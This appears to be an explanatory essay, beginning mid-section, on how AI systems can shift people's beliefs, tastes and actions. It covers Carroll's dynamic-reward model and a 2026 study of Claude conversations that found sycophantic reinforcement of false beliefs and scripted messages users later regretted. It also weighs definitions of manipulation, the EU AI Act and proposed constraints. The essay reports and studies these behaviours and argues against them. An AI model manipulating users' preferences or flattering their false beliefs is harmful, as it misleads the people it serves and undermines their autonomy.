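Tian and colleagues tested goal changes only on simulated people. In one task, the simulated person wants to put an object in one of three trays and doesn't notice that only one has enough room. The robot scores points for getting the object to the right tray with little intervention, and none for changing the person's mind. It still pushes hard at the start, because a person who has switched trays needs less help later. A robot that treats the person's goal as fixed eventually lets the person steer. In another task, the robot influences the simulated person's preferred way of reaching for a cup.

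The simulated person's goal changed because the researchers programmed it to. In a footnote, they add that one could also regard the person's reward as static and only the subgoals as changing. On that view, the person always wanted a tray with room and has only learned which tray has it.

The experiment with real people tested only beliefs about physics. Ten participants used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four targets, while software made the arm drift to one side. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them about the drift, by exaggerating it at first, than when they learned alone. Because the researchers had given everyone the same targets, they could treat a poor command as a sign that the person misunderstood the arm.

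But they had no direct measure of understanding, and participants didn't report understanding the arm any better after being taught. Tian and colleagues suggest that one-minute trials were too short for people to notice a difference. Or people may have learned a better way to move their hands without forming a more accurate belief about the arm, which would be a change in φ.

The researchers also warn about biases that their model leaves out. If a person plans short-sightedly, for example, the network will adjust z to compensate, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

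### One state for everything

Carroll and colleagues avoid having to decide what changed. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, an AI system's action can change both the world, s, and the person's whole cognitive state, which they write as θ and which is c here. The model has two main parts:

- T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) is the probability that action a leads to the new world state s′ and the new cognitive state c′.
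- R_c(s, a, s′) is how a person in cognitive state c would rate that step, even if they were in a different state when it happened.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. After that, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, converting him has the higher total after three steps, with −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

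A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Many people would side with Bob as he originally was, but with Diana as she is after exercising. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right choice, even for someone who knows how each version of the person would rate everything. They concede that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but expect it to be very hard to include everything that matters.

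They also prove something close to Armstrong's third reading. Once a designer has decided how to score whole histories, any problem with changing rewards can be rewritten as one with a single fixed reward, if the state includes everything that has happened so far. So "her preferences changed" and "she has one preference that depends on her past" can describe the same model. The rewriting doesn't help the designer decide how to score the histories.

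Carroll and colleagues call it strange to count a mere change of belief as a change of reward, and in the same appendix they discuss modeling beliefs separately. They think this is important, but point out that it still requires a normative stance. For instance, a designer could score each drink by how Ruth would rate it if her beliefs were correct. The assistant would then gain nothing by misleading her about tea, but the designer would have decided to count her informed ratings instead of her actual ones. Few people would object when the mistake is about milk, but in Bob's case the designer would have to decide which of his new beliefs are mistaken, and whether he would still want the videos without those beliefs.

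Even when a person's beliefs stay the same, it can be unclear whether a change in behavior reflects a change in preferences. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and Carroll and colleagues consider it debatable whether that is a change of reward.

### Sorting real conversations

A study published in January 2026 tried to make a similar separation in practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for three kinds of harm, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

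- *Reality distortion*: the person comes to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the person knows the facts but is pressured into the view that economic needs should come first.
- *Action distortion*: the person still wants to protect the forest, but submits a public comment written by the AI that doesn't express this.

These correspond roughly to q, θ and φ, though the match with θ is loose. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They call a value judgment distorted if it departs from those principles, which means treating the principles as fixed. None of the three labels covers a conversation that changes the principles.

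The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small language model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the ratings mostly measure *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could have led to distortion. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

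| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none detected |
| Action | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In this sample, 0.048 percent is about 720 conversations and 0.018 percent is about 270. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

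Reality distortion most often came from the chatbot agreeing too readily with what users already believed, for instance that they were under surveillance. For value judgments, the chatbot most often judged someone's character, and for actions, it most often wrote a complete script. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

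The categories are hard to distinguish. The rating model's instructions classify a confident claim about someone's hidden motives as a matter of fact and a verdict on their moral character as a value judgment. "Your partner is manipulative" is arguably both. A user who accepts it and ends the relationship may have a new belief about the partner, a new view of what is acceptable, or only a script to follow.

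The ratings are also imprecise. On 50 conversations, the model's rating matched a human's exactly 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. In another check, the first filter removed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and it can't follow a person over time because it analyzes each conversation separately.

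The last column shows no value judgment distortion, but this is weak evidence that none happened. Sharma and colleagues found no clear example to test that part of the method on, and they warn that people may feel regret without telling the chatbot, or may not notice the distortion for years. The method flagged some cases in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, but without a confirmed example it is hard to know how reliable those flags are.

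Regret can also reveal that a person acted against values they still hold, but it is likely to miss someone whose values shifted along with their actions. That person would probably be satisfied, and might thank the chatbot. Most users who showed signs of adopting distorted beliefs kept believing them, and among rated conversations, those with such signs had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

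## What should count as preference manipulation

Regret can't reveal every case of manipulation, so a definition needs another basis. The table shows what changed in each of the five kinds of steering and what the researchers could not determine.

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed by assumption | What researchers measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent shaping | the learner's policy, φ | its payoffs and update rule | moves and payoffs, mostly of programs | whether a person's tastes would stay fixed too |
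| Reward schedules | which rewards people saw, and so what they chose | the value of money to them | choices and earnings | what people believed about the buttons, and whether they grew fond of one |
| Assistive bandit | which options the learner tried, and so q | tastes, θ, and the learner's strategy | rewards of simulated learners | how real people learn, and whether trying things changes their tastes |
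| Controlled exposure | which goods or combinations people tried, and so q | tastes | purchases of imaginary fruit | whether people already have tastes for real goods they haven't tried |
| Training | which snacks people chose, and how they compared van routes | for the van, the reward table; for the snacks, nothing | choices, bids and answers | whether the trained snacks taste better, and whether training on real judgments changes values |

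Preference manipulation could include only changes to basic preferences, or changes to derived preferences as well. The definition could also depend on how the influence worked or whether the person endorses it.

### Counting only changes in basic preferences

Under the narrowest definition, an influence is preference manipulation only if it changes θ, what a person enjoys or values for its own sake. No influence in the table is known to do this, though cue-approach training would qualify if it makes people enjoy the trained snacks more.

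This definition suits teaching that works by giving people information. If a dentist persuades a shopper that fluoride prevents cavities, the shopper goes back to fluoride toothpaste but wants healthy teeth no more than before. The dentist has changed only a derived preference, and so has not manipulated the shopper. But some good teaching changes basic preferences. A music teacher may lead a pupil to love jazz for its own sake, so a change in θ is not enough by itself to make an influence objectionable.

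The definition also misses some steering that looks plainly manipulative. Suppose the assistant's supplier earns a commission on coffee, and the assistant spoils Ruth's tea on purpose. She orders coffee from then on, but she would enjoy a good tea as much as ever. A defender of the definition can answer that this is deception, which is wrong whether or not it counts as preference manipulation.

That answer does not cover the learner that M-FOS exploited in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's payoffs never changed and M-FOS planted no false belief in it, but the learner still ended up worse off.

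In practice, observers can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes by looking at behavior without further assumptions, so anyone accused of changing θ could reply that they had changed only the person's beliefs.

### Counting derived preferences as well

People act on their derived preferences and often report them when asked what they like. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) therefore define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". Ruth's dislike of the office tea counts as a preference under this definition, whatever caused it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) acknowledge that discussions of preference manipulation often cover beliefs too,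 and leave a finer classification for later.

The spoiled tea and the two-button schedules both count as preference manipulation under this definition. The exploited learner also counts if its policy reflects something like a derived preference. The seller who always serves coffee with a biscuit is a harder case, because the seller preserves Ruth's mistaken preference instead of changing it.

Correcting a mistake also changes derived preferences, so the size of the change is a poor measure of manipulation. If a colleague makes Ruth two good cups of tea after the two spoiled ones, her estimate for tea rises by more than it fell. By that measure, the colleague manipulated her more than whoever spoiled the first two. The dentist and the cook whose better soup led Ruth to order more would also count as manipulators.

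Counting only changes that take a belief further from the truth may not fully repair the definition. It would separate the colleague from the assistant, and it would still cover people who came to think that one button had more rewards when both had the same number. But some steering may work through true beliefs. RaCaS made the target button more regular than the other, and people may have chosen it for that reason. And if Ruth forms a taste for tea only as she drinks it, no earlier fact about her taste could make her belief true or false.

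### Judging the process

The assistant in the original story served spoiled tea by accident, while the one on commission does it deliberately. Ruth's estimate for tea ends up the same either way, so no definition based only on what changed in her can tell the two apart. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look instead at the influence itself. They examine four criteria that appear in earlier definitions of manipulation:

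- *Incentive*: the system gets more reward in training if it influences the person.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so can affect the system's own reward. In the two-button task, the adversary's placement of rewards affected what people chose, and their choices determined the adversary's score. One test for intent is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Opponent shapers pass this test because they stop steering a player that doesn't respond to its payoffs.

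These criteria fit the two-button adversary well, since it adapted to each person and put rewards where people would not see them, though it did little harm. In the trust game, harm is the criterion that distinguishes the profit-seeking adversary from the fair one.

A program that chooses the order of a student's math exercises is much harder to classify. Its purpose is to change what the student believes, it may plan many exercises ahead, and the student may not know why one problem follows another. It can therefore meet the first three criteria, so only harm would distinguish it from a manipulator. Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring program would be useless if it did not act on its incentive to change students' beliefs, and that students can meaningfully consent to such influence.

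Judging harm requires a comparison. One could compare Ruth after a year of coffee with Ruth on her first day, but people change anyway, often for the better. One could instead compare her with the person she would have become without the assistant. But Carroll and colleagues point out that for a recommendation system, "without" could mean random recommendations, the newest posts first, a competitor's system or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarized without the system, and whether that would have been good is a political question.

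The criteria of incentive and intent have problems too. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, while an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. If the definition leaves out intent, it covers a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying random actions. If it includes intent, researchers have to establish what a system was planning, and they do not agree on how to do that.

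Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation must be covert, because people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But it is unclear what a person has to know. Ruth sees which drink the assistant brings, but she doesn't know that it has been counting her requests. Ashton and Franklin reject the requirement because they think a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works. For example, a guilt trip can succeed with someone who recognizes it.

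### Asking whether the person endorses it

Someone who signs up for a math course wants it to change what they think, which suggests asking people which influences they accept. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin and colleagues describe two relevant kinds of preference. *Meta-preferences* are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be rid of a racist instinct. *Preference-change preferences* are about how preferences form, so a person might welcome learning from experience but reject subliminal messages.

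Ashton and Franklin give everyday examples of people who wish their preferences were different. A person with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually gave this author a taste for mushrooms would change a basic preference, but the author would welcome the change.

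Meta-preferences also help distinguish the earlier cases of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom an AI trainer nudges off the couch. Both give the same ratings, objecting beforehand and approving afterwards, so a rule that requires prior consent forbids both influences and a rule that accepts later approval allows both. But their meta-preferences may differ. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she liked exercise, while Bob probably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

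Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, but leave it to future research to say when a change is permissible. They suggest that people have good reason to want methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them toward their own goals. The first condition can't be used to define manipulation, because the definition would be circular. They partly address this by drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

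This approach is hardest to apply to people who are still discovering their tastes. In her first week, Ruth has no settled view on whether she wants to become a coffee drinker. If the assistant asks her then, the wording of the question may shape her answer, much as arbitrary numbers shaped the prices people put on unpleasant sounds. If it asks her after she has been drinking coffee for a year, she may approve because the assistant influenced her.

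A system could also change users' meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders ask for users' consent before changing their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They admit that a recommender could get around this by first changing what its users want to want, and they do not know how easy that would be. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, though experiences such as chronic illness can change them.

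Another option is to ask what Ruth would want if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. That would settle the case of the spoiled tea. But Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. The choice of ideal conditions therefore also depends on a meta-preference. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

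Preferences about method are more useful for newcomers because they don't require a settled taste. Ruth may not know whether she likes the office tea, but she can still object to anyone spoiling the milk to decide that for her. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's related argument that hidden influences undermine autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Ruth would explain her choice by saying the tea is bad, without knowing that the assistant made it bad.

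### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these criteria. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
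- This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act therefore relies on process and harm, and does not require proof that a preference changed. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, "material distortion" means a substantial effect that undermines a person's autonomy, not a minor influence. It includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behavior. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on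 prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Manipulation does not have to be intentional to count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the original proposal covered only intended distortion, and that legislators widened it to include distortion that occurs only as an effect. The Commission adds, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. But the Commission does not count a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

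The technique also doesn't have to be hidden. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage that the European Commission reproduces on its website, covers people who are aware of a technique but can't control or resist it.

Two of the Commission's examples show that consent and harm matter. An app that teaches a language by subliminal methods is not manipulative if users know how it works and freely agree to it. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking also falls outside the ban, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

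The ban would presumably not cover the two-button adversary either, since it could cost anyone a few cents at most. It might cover a similar technique in a children's game. Under Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation, the Commission describes a game that studies each child's behavior and delivers unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

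Because the Act refers to informed decisions, it is probably easier to apply to false beliefs than to changed tastes. If the assistant spoils Ruth's tea, her choice of coffee is badly informed. If it made her love coffee, she would know what she was ordering and why. A court might still find that the technique had impaired her free choice. The Commission mentions effects on how people form values, as well as decisions, when it describes subliminal techniques. But a change in θ, the clearest case of manipulation under the narrowest definition, may be among the hardest to bring under Article 5.

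### The proposal to protect preferences

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) responded to the European Parliament's June 2023 draft and proposed closing this kind of gap by also prohibiting AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. They argued that preferences and behavior influence each other, so a system could distort someone's preferences now and harmfully change their behavior much later. For example, a game might give a teenager a taste for gambling that does no damage until the teenager has a salary.

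The final text still refers only to behavior, but the Commission's reading narrows the gap. Harm that has not happened yet counts if it is reasonably likely, no matter when it would occur. Recital 29 also includes harms that accumulate over time. A regulator could therefore act against the gambling game early if it could show that such harm was reasonably likely. The game would remain legal if nobody could predict the harm, as would any system that changed people's tastes without significantly harming anyone.

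Whether the law should cover those cases too depends partly on what a regulator can prove. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman use the same broad definition of preference as the 2022 paper, so almost any successful advertisement would change a preference. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the word "distort" to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and that word implies an undistorted preference for comparison. They can record behavior, but they would have to infer preferences. However, the current law already requires a counterfactual judgment about what people would otherwise have decided.

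Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not include the proposal. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, they added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The other rules on prohibited practices are generally unchanged, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

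Other EU laws apply to less serious cases. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, and the Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. This could matter for a seller who, like the two-button adversary, controls which true facts people see. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or pressure users. In November 2026, a leaked draft showed plans to blacklist ten specific designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). With such a list, a regulator could identify a banned design without first working out how it had affected anyone's preferences.

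### Setting limits on how preferences develop

A different response is to accept that AI systems will influence what people want and to limit how they do it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes this on the grounds that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system that deals with them for long can't leave their preferences untouched. In its model, the system tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

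- *Inner coherence*: it does not set the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values persistently against each other.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, the person does not regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences do not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the person's factual errors, where they affect preferences, are not expected to grow.
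- *Empowerment*: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Together, these constraints can separate cases that some of them can't separate alone. Bob approves of his conspiracy videos by the end, so reflective endorsement would not protect him. A strict limit on influence would protect him, but it might also rule out Diana's trainer, because her ratings change by the same amounts as his. The other constraints have to separate the two cases. Bob's new beliefs are false, which violates epistemic integrity, while exercise may bring Diana's daily habits closer to her long-term goals.

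The limit on influence is the easiest to write down. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the baseline, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where E stands for the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The gap must stay below one limit at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay below another.

In the soup example, the choice of π₀ can determine whether the cook's plan is allowed. When the cook took trouble over the soup, Ruth's fondness for soup rose by 0.005 a day, or 0.05 over ten days. If the cook under π₀ takes no trouble, the daily gaps in her fondness add up to 0.005 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.275. If the cook under π₀ takes the same trouble simply because good soup is part of the job, the gaps add up to zero. A limit of 0.2 would therefore forbid the plan under the first π₀ and allow it under the second.

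Epistemic integrity also has a gap, because it forbids only increases in error. It rules out the spoiled tea, which increases Ruth's error about good tea from 0.3 to 0.675. But suppose it also covers her beliefs about her own tastes, and she thinks coffee is worth 9 and a biscuit 1 when each is worth 5. A seller who always serves them together keeps both errors at 4, which the constraint allows. If she instead starts with estimates of 7 and 1, the same honest servings reduce her error about the biscuit from 4 to 3 but raise her error about coffee from 2 to 3. The seller then violates the constraint, because it applies to each belief separately.

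*Constructive Alignment* does not specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline, and presents the five constraints as one possible set. It also concedes that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention works badly when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because an intervention may then restore their agency. Although the model represents preferences and beliefs separately, the system would have to infer both from what people do and say.

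One way to choose a baseline is to look at the system's role. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with a person's preferences means once those preferences change, and that designers should instead follow standards suited to the system's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. For the office assistant, the standard might be a considerate colleague who makes the drinks. Such a colleague could recommend the coffee but should not spoil the milk. It is less clear whether the colleague should keep offering tea to someone who has asked for coffee every day for a year.
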